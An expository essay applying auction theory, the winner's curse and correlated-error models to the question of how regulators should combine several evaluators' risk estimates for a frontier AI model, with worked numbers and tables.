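# Open or sealed reports when several evaluators judge one AI model's risk

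## Several estimates of one risk, and the winner's curse

More than one evaluator often judges a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. An evaluator is a person or organisation that estimates how much risk a model poses. The company that built the model tests it for dangerous abilities, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR test some of the same models. These evaluators work from overlapping but different evidence, and they can reach different estimates of the same model's risk.

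Evaluators can report in two ways. With sealed reports, each evaluator settles on a judgement before seeing anyone else's, as bidders do when they hand in closed envelopes. With visible disclosure, evaluators see one another's interim judgements before they settle their own. Two bodies of research suggest opposite answers about which to choose. Auction theorists found that bidders who watch one another can correct a mistake that sealed bidders have to guess at. Researchers who study herding found that people who watch one another may herd, which means giving others' visible judgements so much weight that their own evidence is lost to the group. Both bodies of research start from the problem of what to do with several noisy estimates of one unknown quantity.

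### A model of the estimates

Let h be the true hazard of a model on a logarithmic scale to base ten, so that one unit is a factor of ten. Evaluator i reports a hazard estimate

x_i = h + b + e_i

where b is the shared error, the same for every evaluator, and e_i is the private error, peculiar to evaluator i. Private errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If every evaluator gives the model too little time to show what it can do, all the estimates come out too low together, and that is b. If one team happens on a prompt that draws out a dangerous ability and another team misses it, the difference between them is in the e_i.

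The log scale suits risk because a hazard estimate is usually the chance that the model has some ability, times the chance that someone misuses it, times the chance that defences fail. Errors in the factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models hiring panels, grant committees and juries of AI models with much the same parts: a true quality, a bias that the judges may share, and noise.

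### Where the winner's curse comes from

The winner's curse, the problem with picking one estimate out of several, got its name in the oil business. In the early 1960s the Atlantic Refining Company bid at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico and won nearly everything it bid on. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bidding science saved*, a magazine article based on the recollections of the geophysicist Ed Capen, the company had overbid, and its budget was strained for a couple of years. Before a later sale, the geologists lowered their success ratios, the geophysicists shrank their targets, and the research department took off another 30 percent or so. Each group made its cut without knowing about the others, and Atlantic bought nothing.

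Capen and two colleagues, Clapp and Campbell, published their explanation in a 1971 paper that introduced the phrase "winner's curse". Suppose several companies survey the same tract and their estimates are right on average. Some will still be too high and some too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued and lose the ones they have undervalued. Selecting the highest bid is enough to cause this, even if no surveyor is an optimist. *On Competitive Bidding* later put the hypothesis into a formal model and established it much more generally.

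Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, repeats the trio's figures for the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope. The winning bids totaled $900 million, and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77 percent of the tracts, and at least four times as much on 26 percent. Among bidders the engineers considered serious, the highest bid was commonly five to ten times the lowest, and could be a hundred times the lowest.

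These numbers are consistent with the story but don't prove it, as Thaler concedes. The later evidence on profits is mixed. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen, whose work Thaler reviews, studied 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value, with 62 percent of the leases dry. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau made different assumptions about prices and discount rates and found that the firms made a profit, although 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by scaling all their bids down. Some economists doubted the whole account. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, mention the suspicion that talk of a curse was a way to get rivals to bid less. Capen gave this some support when he recalled that the company's head of research saw publication as "legalized collusion". The statistical effect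 does not depend on which account of the history is right.

Thaler distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse. In the first, the winning bid exceeds the value of the tract, so the company loses money. In the second, the tract is worth less than the company's expert estimated, so the winner is disappointed even if it makes a profit. The second version is the one to carry over to AI risk because it requires only an estimate and a selection, not a price.

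### Private values and common values

In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), William Vickrey studied bidders who each know what the object is worth to them and are unsure only what it is worth to the others. Economists call this private values. A bidder who wins learns that the others want the object less, which gives her no reason to want it less herself. The winner's curse is therefore not part of Vickrey's theory, though people sometimes think it is because his name is so closely tied to sealed bidding.

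Vickrey proposed a sealed auction for such bidders, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders then do best to bid exactly what the item is worth to them. Their own bid affects only whether they win, so bidding lower risks losing an item they could have bought for less than that value, and bidding higher risks paying more than it.

The winner's curse requires a common value, a quantity that is the same for everyone but unknown, such as the oil under a tract. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), written for that year's economics prize, credits Robert Wilson with the first equilibrium analysis of this case, in 1969. In his model, each bidder's estimate equals the true value plus noise. The winner can infer that the other estimates were lower than hers, so she should value the tract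 less than she did when she submitted her sealed bid.

The advice to bid one's own estimate in Vickrey's second-price auction fails when the item has a common value. If everyone follows it, the winner pays the second-highest estimate. With three bidders, that is the middle estimate, which is right on average. With four or more, it is above the true value on average. If errors are normally distributed in dollars, the excess is about 0.3 standard deviations with four bidders, 0.5 with five and 1.0 with ten. Larger groups also did worse in second-price experiments reported by Thaler. Small groups made about half the profit that theory predicts for rational bidders, while groups of six or seven lost $2.15 per auction where theory predicted a gain of $3.95.

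Vickrey came close to the issue in one passage, where he remarked that when wholesalers will all resell in the same retail market, appraising a lot for oneself may differ little from estimating what others will think it is worth. He treated this as a question of how much appraisal work bidders must do, and did not discuss the errors in their appraisals.

A model's hazard is a common value in this sense. The model is as dangerous as it is, whoever measures it.

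### How large the error is

In an oil sale, the highest estimate wins. But suppose a company may release a model as soon as any one of n evaluators finds the risk tolerable, or that it simply quotes the most reassuring report it has. The company is then relying on the lowest hazard estimate. Since h and b are the same for every evaluator, that estimate comes from the one with the lowest private error.

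Its average size takes one step of probability. Write m_n for the expected value of the largest of n independent standard normal variables. For the largest to fall at x, one of the n has to fall at x, which can happen in n ways, and the other n − 1 have to fall below it. With φ for the standard normal density and Φ for its cumulative distribution, this gives

m_n = n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx

the integral running over the whole line. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general formula and code to evaluate it. The normal curve is symmetric, so the smallest of n averages −m_n, and the average error of the most lenient report is

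b − σ·m_n.

The second term, −σ·m_n, is the winner's curse. It comes on top of whatever error the evaluators share.

Exact values of m_n are known for small n. The average gap between the largest and smallest of n standard normals is twice m_n, and *Mean Width of a Regular Simplex* (2011) gives this gap as 2/√π for n = 2 and 3/√π for n = 3, so m_2 = 0.564 and m_3 = 0.846. A table from the University of Washington lists m_5 = 1.163 and m_10 = 1.539. Its entry for n = 3, .34628, is a misprint for .84628.

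If σ = 1, a typical private error is a factor of ten. Suppose five evaluators report independently with no shared error. Each is right on average on the log scale, but the lowest of the five estimates is on average 1.163 units too low. Since 10^1.163 ≈ 14.6, the most lenient report understates the risk about fifteenfold, and a true risk of one in a thousand would be reported as roughly one in fifteen thousand. The lowest estimate falls below the truth unless all five evaluators err upward, so it understates the risk 31 times in 32.

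Skill gives an evaluator little influence under this rule. Arbuzov considers ten bidders, one of whom has a perfect estimate. That bidder wins only if the other nine all underestimate the value, which happens about once in five hundred auctions. Similarly, a perfect evaluator among ten gives the most lenient report only if the other nine all overestimate the risk.

The curse grows quickly with the first few evaluators and then more slowly. Going from one evaluator to two adds 0.564σ, about as much as going from ten to thirty-five. The size of σ matters far more, and σ is hard to know, but a rough check works without it. On a log scale, the lowest report is too low by, on average, half the average gap between the highest and lowest reports. On an ordinary scale, this corresponds to the square root of the ratio between them. If reports typically span a factor of ten, which was within the common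 range for serious oil bids, the lowest is about three times too low. If they span a factor of a hundred, it is ten times too low. The check requires seeing all the reports, and it can't detect b, which shifts every report by the same amount and so doesn't change the gap.

### When evaluators err together

So far the private errors have been independent. Evaluators who run the same published tests, hire from the same small field or get the same limited access from the developer will tend to miss in the same direction on the same model. Let ρ be the correlation between any two evaluators' errors. A standard device, found for example in *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026), splits each error into a common draw and an own draw:

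e_i = σ(√ρ·c + √(1−ρ)·u_i)

Here c and the u_i are independent standard normals. The common draw c moves all the reports together. It has no influence on which report is lowest, and it averages zero over many models. Only the own draws u_i are open to selection, so the curse shrinks to

−σ√(1−ρ)·m_n.

Owen and Steck had already shown in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (1962) how to get such averages for any ρ from those at ρ = 0. With σ = 1, the lowest of five reports understates the hazard by a factor of about 6.6 at ρ = 0.5, compared with 14.6 at ρ = 0.

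That sounds like good news, but nobody has become more accurate. Each evaluator is still off by σ, just as before. The cost appears as soon as someone tries to average. The mean of k correlated reports has variance σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/k], because the common draw passes through untouched and only the own draws cancel. An average of independent reports has variance σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal shows that k correlated evaluators average out error only as well as

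k / [1 + (k−1)ρ]

independent ones. However large k becomes, this effective number stays below 1/ρ. Arbuzov's example is a committee of twelve whose biases correlate at 0.9, which removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent members would. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, made the general point four decades ago: a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

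| Evaluators | m_n | Lowest report too low by, ρ = 0 | Lowest report too low by, ρ = 0.5 | Effective number, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 3.7 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.846 | 7.0 times | 4.0 times | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 14.6 times | 6.6 times | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 34.6 times | 12.2 times | 1.8 |

*Private errors of a factor of ten (σ = 1), no shared error b; factors are averages on the log scale.*

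Researchers have measured ρ for panels of AI models that act as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Those judges' shared errors persisted across changes in model family, prompt style and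 training seed.

These judges were language models marking short texts, and a government institute and a nonprofit may have either less or more in common than two language models do. But even a moderate correlation between evaluators' errors makes a large difference, since at ρ = 0.4 five evaluators count as about two independent ones.

Under the two formulas, anything that makes evaluators more alike reduces the winner's curse. If they all copied one another perfectly, the curse would vanish, but their estimates together would contain no more information than one evaluator's. Closer agreement is therefore poor evidence that the estimates are better.

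### Allowing for the selection in advance

The winner's curse affects people who don't account for the selection. If an official knows that she will act on the lowest of five independent reports, and σ is a factor of ten, she can multiply that report by fifteen and be right on average (leaving b aside). Bidders can make the same allowance. Thaler distinguishes a tract's expected value given a bidder's estimate from its expected value given both that estimate and the fact that the bidder won. A rational bidder uses the second and avoids the curse. Arbuzov likewise limits the figure σ·m_n to evaluators who neither shade their bids nor shrink their estimates.

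How much a bidder should correct for the winner's curse depends on the number of rivals. In Kagel and Levin's experiments, each bidder receives an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere within a known distance ε of the true value. The highest of n estimates is too high by ε(n−1)/(n+1) on average, which is 60 percent of ε with four bidders and 75 percent with seven. Atlantic's team eventually adopted a cruder rule with a steeper discount. They advised bidding about 30 percent of the estimated value, adjusted for competition and uncertainty, though part of that discount was to leave room for profit.

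People make this allowance badly. Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and paper clips, each jar worth $8, to business students. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. Kagel and Levin's inexperienced bidders lost $2.57 per auction over the first nine auctions, when theory predicted a profit of $1.90, and 82 percent of their winning bids were above the item's expected value to a bidder who knew their estimate was the highest. Experience helped in groups of three or four, but in groups of six or seven, bidders who had taken part in an earlier experiment still lost money on average. Managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts as part of their job, did no better than students. The experimenters thought the managers had learned rules of thumb for their own trade without learning the reason behind them.

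Those bidders knew ε and the number of rivals, but an evaluator of an AI model has to guess σ and ρ, and may not know how many others are reporting or whether anyone will pick out the most lenient report. It is also unclear who should make the correction. Atlantic left its sale with nothing because several people had each made the correction privately. Similarly, if every evaluator raises its estimate in case it is the lowest, and the official who reads the reports raises the lowest one again, the final estimate of the hazard will be too high.

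An evaluator that could see the others' interim judgements would find out before committing itself if its own estimate lay far below the rest, and could ask what the others had noticed. But it would also be tempted to move toward their estimates whether or not they had noticed anything, which would raise ρ. Seeing interim judgements might therefore supply the allowance that a sealed evaluator has to guess at, or it might destroy the independence that made several evaluators worth having.

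## What an open ascending auction reveals that a sealed one hides

Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, compared sealed-bid auctions with auctions in which bidders see one another drop out as the price rises. They proved that the open auction earns the seller at least as much on average, and usually more. Their proof depends on what the remaining bidders learn from each exit, which bidders in a sealed auction have to guess.

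### Symmetric bidders and affiliated signals

In Milgrom and Weber's model, n bidders compete for one object. Each bidder has a private signal, a single number such as a survey team's estimate of the oil in a tract. The object's value to a bidder can depend on her own signal, everyone else's signals and facts nobody has observed yet. Vickrey's private values and a common value V are both special cases.

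The bidders' signals all follow the same distribution, and it makes no difference which rival holds which signal. The bidders are risk-neutral, so they care only about average profit. Using a single number per bidder is a stronger assumption than it looks, because that number has to sum up everything she knows about the object and about what her rivals have probably found.

The assumption that drives the results is affiliation. Roughly, signals are affiliated if a high value of one makes high values of the others more likely. The exact condition concerns the joint density f of all the variables. For any two lists of values z and z′,

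f(z ∨ z′) · f(z ∧ z′) ≥ f(z) · f(z′)

where z ∨ z′ takes the larger number at each position and z ∧ z′ takes the smaller. With two bidders whose signals can only be high (H) or low (L), this reduces to

f(H,H) · f(L,L) ≥ f(H,L) · f(L,H).

Suppose both signals are high 35 percent of the time, both are low 35 percent of the time, and each mixed case occurs 15 percent of the time. The left side is then 0.1225 and the right side is 0.0225, so the signals are affiliated. The condition is stricter than positive correlation because it must hold for every pair of lists, not just as an overall tendency. For independent signals, the two sides are equal.

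Signals are affiliated when each equals a common value plus an independent, normally distributed error. A high survey result suggests there is a lot of oil, which makes high results in the other surveys more likely. The model also allows some cases where the errors are positively correlated. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites several empirical tests that support the assumption of affiliation in the auctions they covered.

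If the signals are affiliated and some quantity rises with them, learning that one signal is higher can only raise that quantity's expected value. The proofs use this result repeatedly.

### The sealed bid

Take Vickrey's sealed second-price auction. Write v(x, y) for the expected value of the object to a bidder whose own signal is x and whose highest rival signal is y. In equilibrium, a bidder with signal x bids

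v(x, x) = E[V | own signal = x, highest rival signal = x].

A bidder with signal x bids v(x, x), as if she were tied for the highest signal. This is her best bid even though ties almost never happen. Suppose her rivals all use the same rule and the highest signal among them is y. If she wins, she pays v(y, y) for an object worth v(x, y) to her. Since v rises with the bidder's own signal, she profits when x is above y and loses when x is below y. She therefore wants to win exactly when her signal is the highest, and a bid of v(x, x) does this. A higher bid would add only wins that lose money, and a lower one would give up only wins that make money.

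The rule allows for the winner's curse. A bidder who assumes that her signal ties for the highest also assumes that the remaining signals are lower, so she lowers her estimate. But she has to guess how much lower those signals are.

### The open auction, exit by exit

In most forms of open auction, bidders can start bidding late or stay silent. Milgrom and Weber analyse a stricter version, the Japanese auction, in which a clock raises the price continuously and everyone sees when each bidder drops out for good. It is named after a Japanese practice in which bidders hold down a button for as long as they are willing to pay the displayed price. Lovo (2021), in *Auctions with interdependent values*, describes the same game as a room that bidders leave one at a time and cannot re-enter.

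With three bidders, number them so that their signals run x₁ < x₂ < x₃. None of them knows this order at the start.

While all three bidders are still in, each considers what the object would be worth if both rivals left now. All three follow the same rule, under which a higher signal means a later exit, so two rivals who left together would have equal signals. A bidder with signal x stays until the price reaches the expected value of the object if all three signals equal x. At any lower price, she would be glad to win even if her rivals both quit at that moment.

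The bidder with the lowest signal reaches her limit first and leaves. The other two know the rule, so they can infer her signal, x₁, from the price at which she left.

Each of the two remaining bidders had assumed that the departed bidder's signal equalled her own, and now replaces that assumption with the true signal, x₁. A bidder with signal x stays until the price reaches the expected value given that she and her remaining rival both have signal x and the departed bidder has x₁. Both lower their limits because the departed bidder left before either of them would have.

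The bidder with signal x₂ leaves next, and the auction ends. The winner pays

E[V | signals x₂, x₂ and x₁]

for an object whose expected value, given all three signals, is E[V | x₃, x₂, x₁]. Since x₃ is above x₂, she expects a profit.

With more bidders, those who remain recalculate after every exit. Milgrom and Weber describe the auction as having two phases. In the first, the n − 2 bidders with the lowest signals reveal them by leaving. In the second, the last two compete in what amounts to a second-price auction, with the other signals public.

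In this equilibrium, no bidder would change her behaviour even if she could see every signal. The winner pays less than the object's expected value given all the signals, and a loser who had stayed in long enough to win would have paid more than that value. A sealed auction doesn't guarantee this, because the winner has to guess at the other bidders' signals when she decides how much to allow for them.

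### Three bidders with normal errors

We can calculate the difference between the formats when each signal is V plus an independent normal error with standard deviation σ, and the bidders have no prior view of V (a flat prior). *Sequential equilibria of asymmetric ascending auctions* (Wilson, 1998) shows that bidding rules in ascending auctions become simple under assumptions of this kind. With a flat prior, strategies are linear in logarithms when signals are log-normal, and a similar construction works for normal signals.

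Start with the sealed auction. A bidder with signal x supposes that one rival also has x and that the third signal lies somewhere below. Let t = (x − V)/σ be the amount by which x exceeds the true value, in standard deviations. With φ and Φ as before, two signals at x contribute a factor φ(t) each, and a third signal below x contributes Φ(t). Her expected overestimate, in units of σ, is therefore

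∫ t φ(t)² Φ(t) dt / ∫ φ(t)² Φ(t) dt.

In the denominator, φ(t)² is symmetric around zero, so Φ(t) can be replaced by its average of ½. That gives ½ ∫ φ(t)² dt = 1/(4√π). In the numerator, t φ(t)² is the derivative of −φ(t)²/2, so integration by parts turns the integral into ½ ∫ φ(t)³ dt = 1/(4π√3). The ratio is 1/√(3π) ≈ 0.326, and the equilibrium bid is

x − σ/√(3π) ≈ x − 0.326σ.

The sealed price is the second-highest bid, which comes from the middle of the three signals. On average, that signal equals the true value and the bid is 0.326σ below the signal, so the price averages 0.326σ below the true value.

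In the open auction, a flat prior makes the expected value of V given all three signals equal to their plain average. While everyone is in, a bidder with signal x stays until the price reaches (x + x + x)/3 = x. The first exit therefore comes at a price of exactly x₁. After that, a bidder with signal x stays until (2x + x₁)/3, so the final price is

(2x₂ + x₁)/3.

The middle signal averages V, and the lowest of the three averages V − 0.846σ (using the figure for m₃ from the previous section). The open price therefore averages 0.846σ/3 ≈ 0.282σ below the true value.

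Suppose a tract is worth $100 million, σ is $10 million, and the survey estimates are 92, 101 and 110. In the sealed auction, the bids are 88.7, 97.7 and 106.7, and the price is 97.7. In the open auction, the first bidder leaves at 92. The second then lowers her limit from 101 to 98, the third lowers hers from 110 to 104, and the auction ends at 98.

If the surveys are 80, 101 and 103 instead, the sealed price is still 97.7, because the lowest bid has no effect on it. The three signals average only 94.7, so the sealed winner has overpaid by about 3 on the combined evidence. In the open auction, the exit at 80 lowers the second bidder's limit to 94, so the winner pays slightly less than the average. The open price is higher than the sealed price when the two lowest signals are less than about 0.98σ apart, and lower otherwise.

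The average gain to the seller is 0.044σ, or less than half a million dollars on this tract. But the comparison changes as the number of bidders, n, grows. The open price is always the average of all the signals with the winner's replaced by the runner-up's, so on average it falls short of the true value by 1/n of the gap between the top two signals. The same integrals give the sealed prices, including those for a first-price auction, in which the winner pays her own bid.

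| Bidders | First-price sealed | Second-price sealed | Open ascending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.208 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.661 | 0.326 | 0.282 |
| 5 | 0.385 | 0.193 | 0.134 |
| 10 | 0.224 | 0.111 | 0.054 |

*Average shortfall of the price below the true value, in units of σ; normal errors, flat prior, equilibrium bidding.*

The shortfall is also the winner's average profit. Open bidding cuts that profit by about 13 percent with three bidders and by about half with ten. But the larger reduction comes from switching from a sealed first-price auction to a sealed second-price one.

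### The linkage principle

The order of the columns holds generally. Milgrom and Weber proved that with affiliated signals and risk-neutral, symmetric bidders, the open auction brings in at least as much on average as the second-price auction, which brings in at least as much as the first-price auction. The reason, now called the linkage principle, is that tying the price to more information related to the winner's own signal raises the seller's expected revenue. In a first-price auction, the price depends only on the winner's bid. In a second-price auction it depends on one rival's signal, and in an open auction it depends on the signals of all the losers.

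The three-bidder example shows where the extra money comes from. In the sealed auction, the bidder with the middle signal sets the price, and she bids as if the top signal were no higher than hers. On that assumption, she expects the lowest signal to be about 0.977σ below her own. But the top signal is higher than hers, which is evidence that V, and therefore the lowest signal, is higher than she assumed. The actual gap between the middle and lowest signals averages only 0.846σ, so her bid assumes a lowest signal that is too low on average. In the open auction, she sees the lowest signal and uses the actual gap. Since that signal has a weight of one third, the price rises by an average of (0.977σ − 0.846σ)/3, which is the 0.044σ found above.

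Lovo gives a general argument that also covers the first-price auction. Let W(z, x) be the average price that a winner pays if her signal is x but she bids as though it were z. In a first-price auction, W doesn't depend on x, because she pays what she bids. In a second-price auction, W rises with x even when z is fixed, because a bidder with a high signal tends to face rivals with high signals. W₁ is the rate at which W rises with z, and W₂ is the rate at which it rises with x.

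In equilibrium, nobody gains by bidding as though her signal were slightly different. This requires

W₁(x, x) = [v(x, x) − W(x, x)] · g(x|x)/G(x|x)

where G(y|x) is the probability that the highest rival signal is below y, given her own signal x, and g is the matching density. Now compare two auctions, A and B, where W₂ is at least as large in A. Let Δ(x) be the price in A minus the price in B for a winner with signal x. Subtracting one condition from the other gives

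Δ′(x) = −[g(x|x)/G(x|x)] · Δ(x) + [W₂ᴬ(x, x) − W₂ᴮ(x, x)].

The two prices are equal at the lowest possible signal, so Δ starts at zero. Whenever Δ is negative, neither term on the right is negative, so Δ cannot fall. Δ therefore never becomes negative, and A earns at least as much as B.

Klemperer's *A Survey of Auction Theory* puts the same idea in terms of profit. The winner profits because she knows something others don't, and she profits less the more closely the price follows information related to hers. Milgrom and Weber cite the extreme case of a first-price auction in which two bidders hold the same good survey and a third holds a worse but independent one. The two well-informed bidders make no profit on average, while the third may make some.

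### Why the seller publishes appraisals

The argument also applies when the extra information comes from the seller rather than a losing bidder. If she has her own appraisal that is affiliated with the bidders' signals and publishes it before the sale, the average price rises or stays the same in all three formats.

In a simple example, two bidders each have a signal of the true value, with normal errors of standard deviation σ. Without an appraisal, each bids her own signal, and the price is the lower of the two, which averages 0.564σ below the true value. If the seller publishes an estimate x₀ that is as noisy as theirs, a bidder with signal x bids (2x + x₀)/3. Since x₀ is right on average, the price now averages two thirds of 0.564σ, or 0.376σ, below the true value, so the seller gains 0.188σ on average.

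Milgrom and Weber found that a seller who publishes only favourable appraisals, reports only a summary, or adds random noise gets no higher a price on average than one who discloses everything. Bidders who know that the seller withholds bad appraisals will treat silence as bad news.

The result holds on average, so a bad appraisal can still lower the price of a particular object. The seller has to commit to publishing before she knows what the appraisal will be, and bidders have to believe what she publishes. Milgrom and Weber suggest that an auction house's reputation could provide that trust. If there is a minimum price, bad news may keep some bidders away, but the result still holds if the seller adjusts the minimum so that the same bidders take part.

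### What the theorem does not claim

In equilibrium, bidders avoid the winner's curse in both sealed and open auctions. The bidder with the highest signal wins in either format, and with three bidders that signal is 0.846σ too high on average. She allows for this when she bids, so she makes a profit on average. Milgrom and Weber write that the information in an open auction weakens the winner's curse, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains the result in similar words. This wording can give the impression that only sealed bidders fall victim to the curse.

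Bidders in a sealed auction build a larger allowance into their bids because they are less sure how bad the others' news is, so the seller receives a lower price. The 0.044σ she gains in an open auction comes out of the winner's profit, so bidders who could choose the format in advance would choose the sealed one.

The theorem also assumes that bidders already know how to make the correction. The bidders in Kagel and Levin's experiments often didn't, and whether people like them learn from watching others exit is a question for experiments. If they bid their own estimates uncorrected, an open auction could help them correct that mistake, which would be a different benefit from the one in the theorem. Correcting it could even lower the price, because they would stop overpaying.

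The ranking of prices also doesn't measure how much the bidders learn. Suppose a tract consists of three separate plots, each worth anything from zero to $1 million with equal probability, and each bidder surveys one plot without error. The value of the tract is the sum of the three signals, which are independent. A sealed bidder with signal x supposes that one rival also has x and that the other's signal averages x/2, so she bids 2.5x. The middle bid sets the price, which averages $1.25 million because the middle signal averages $0.5 million. In the open auction, the price is twice the middle signal plus the lowest, which also averages $1.25 million. When the first bidder drops out, the other two learn exactly what one plot is worth, but the seller earns no more on average. A high top signal is no evidence about the other plots, so the sealed bidder's guess about the lowest signal was already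 right on average. Klemperer notes in his survey that all the standard auctions earn the same on average when signals are independent and bidders are risk-neutral and symmetric, even if the value is common.

### Limits of the result

Two bidders gain nothing from an open format, because the first exit ends the auction before anyone can use what it reveals. This is why the second-price and open columns match in the first row of the table.

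Even with many bidders, the open auction never fully reveals the winner's signal, which is the most extreme one. The clock stops when the runner-up leaves, so the others learn only that the winner's signal was higher than the runner-up's. A sealed first-price auction also reveals some information once the result is out, because the winning bid puts an upper limit on every losing signal. Milgrom and Weber point out that for many kinds of error, including normally distributed errors, the price then comes close to the true value as the number of bidders grows, even if no single bidder knows much.

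The ranking also depends on bidders' attitudes to risk. Risk-averse bidders raise their bids in a first-price auction to improve their chances of winning, so it can earn more than a second-price auction. The open auction keeps its advantage over the second-price auction if bidders' aversion to risk doesn't change with their wealth. In other cases, partial information can make a risk-averse bidder less willing to pay on average.

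The linkage principle can fail when more than one unit is sold. *On The Failure of the Linkage Principle in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Perry and Reny, 1997) gives a counterexample using a Vickrey auction with two bidders and two units. The principle can also fail when bidders have tight budgets, as *On the failure of the linkage principle with financially constrained bidders* (Parreiras and Fang, 2003) shows. A bidder who has already bid all her money can lower her bid after bad news but can't raise it after good news.

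The general ranking of prices also no longer applies when bidders differ from one another. Vickrey had already found that when bidders draw their values from different distributions, a first-price auction can earn more or less than a second-price auction. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that several results for common values are also sensitive to differences between bidders. The ascending auction may still have equilibria in these cases, and Wilson constructs some.

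Differences between bidders also make exits harder to read. In the symmetric model, a bidder's exit price reveals her signal because everyone follows the same rule and everyone knows it. If one bidder has a smaller budget or a less accurate survey, her rivals must know that to work out what she saw. A bidder who has run out of money may leave at the same price as one whose survey found little oil, and the remaining bidders may mistake the first for the second.

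## What carries over from bidders to risk evaluators

Bidders in an auction know in advance that the highest bid wins. A risk evaluation has no winner until someone decides how to use the reports. An official might let a company release a model as soon as one evaluator finds the risk tolerable, wait until all of them do, or average their estimates. Depending on the rule, the same reports can produce a large winner's curse, no curse, or a curse in the opposite direction.

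### Who wins under each rule

Suppose the official tolerates hazards up to a fixed limit, and each of five evaluators approves a model if its own estimate of the hazard is below that limit. If one approval is enough, the model passes when the lowest estimate is below the limit. A majority vote requires the median estimate to be below it, and a unanimous vote requires the highest to be.

With five independent evaluators, the lowest estimate is too low by 1.163σ on average, and the highest is too high by the same amount. The median and the mean are right on average, as is the report of a single evaluator whom the official names in advance.

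| Rule | Average error | Releases a model ten times over the line | Blocks a model ten times under the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one approves | −1.163σ | 58% | 0.01% |
| All five approve | +1.163σ | 0.01% | 58% |
| Majority approves | 0 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Average is below the line | 0 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| One evaluator, named in advance | 0 | 16% | 16% |

*Five evaluators with independent private errors of a factor of ten (σ = 1) and no shared error.*

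Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied the case where one approval is enough for a project to go ahead. In one example, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by spraying sulfates into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms, so the spraying goes ahead. Even if all the countries want what is best for the world and their estimates are right on average, the project goes ahead too often, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a veto creates the reverse problem, as when one permanent member of the UN Security Council blocks a resolution that the other members think worthwhile.

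An average has no winner's curse because the weights are fixed before anyone reads the reports. An official who sees the five numbers and drops the one that seems out of line is selecting again. The type of average also matters. On the logarithmic scale, reports of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 average to 1 in 1,000. The plain average of the three probabilities is about 1 in 270, because the most severe report dominates it.

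When errors are normal, the median is noisier than the average (with five evaluators, its standard deviation is 0.54σ, compared with 0.45σ for the average), but a single extreme report distorts it less.

Officials and evaluators can also keep a lopsided rule and correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues work out how cautious each agent should be when any one of them can act alone. In their example, the true values of projects are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in each agent's estimates have the same standard deviation. A lone agent should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With two agents, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above about 1. Each agent asks what the project would be worth if all the others had decided against it, because only then does its own decision settle the matter. A sealed bidder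 reasons in much the same way when she assumes that her signal ties for the highest.

This correction removes the bias but leaves extra noise. With five evaluators, after the official adds back the 1.163σ, the lowest estimate still has a standard deviation of 0.67σ, about one and a half times that of the average of the five estimates.

Averaging takes more work than stopping at the first veto, because every evaluator has to finish its work. Arbuzov compares employers who let any of three interviewers veto an applicant, which amounts to hiring on the lowest judgement, with employers who average the three judgements. Employers who average hire people whose chance of success is 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points higher, but they need three interviews per applicant, compared with about 1.45 for employers who stop at the first veto.

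Some people doubt that acting alone is a problem at all. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history doesn't clearly favour their advice to conform. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. Similarly, under the error formula, the most lenient report is right on average if evaluators share a bias toward severity of just the right size, but an official would have to know the size of that bias to rely on this.

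### Applicants who can try again

Even without an official rule, a company can make the most lenient evaluator decisive by asking one evaluator after another until one approves. Economists have studied this in bank lending, where someone rejected by one bank can apply to the next.

In Broecker (1990), in *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition*, each bank runs its own imperfect test on applicants. The more banks there are, the more applicants pass at least one test, so the average borrower gets worse. Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner’s Curse in Banking*, works through a simpler version with fixed interest rates. If each bank recognises a bad risk with probability p, and the tests are independent, a bad applicant who keeps trying gets a loan from one of n banks with probability

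1 − pⁿ.

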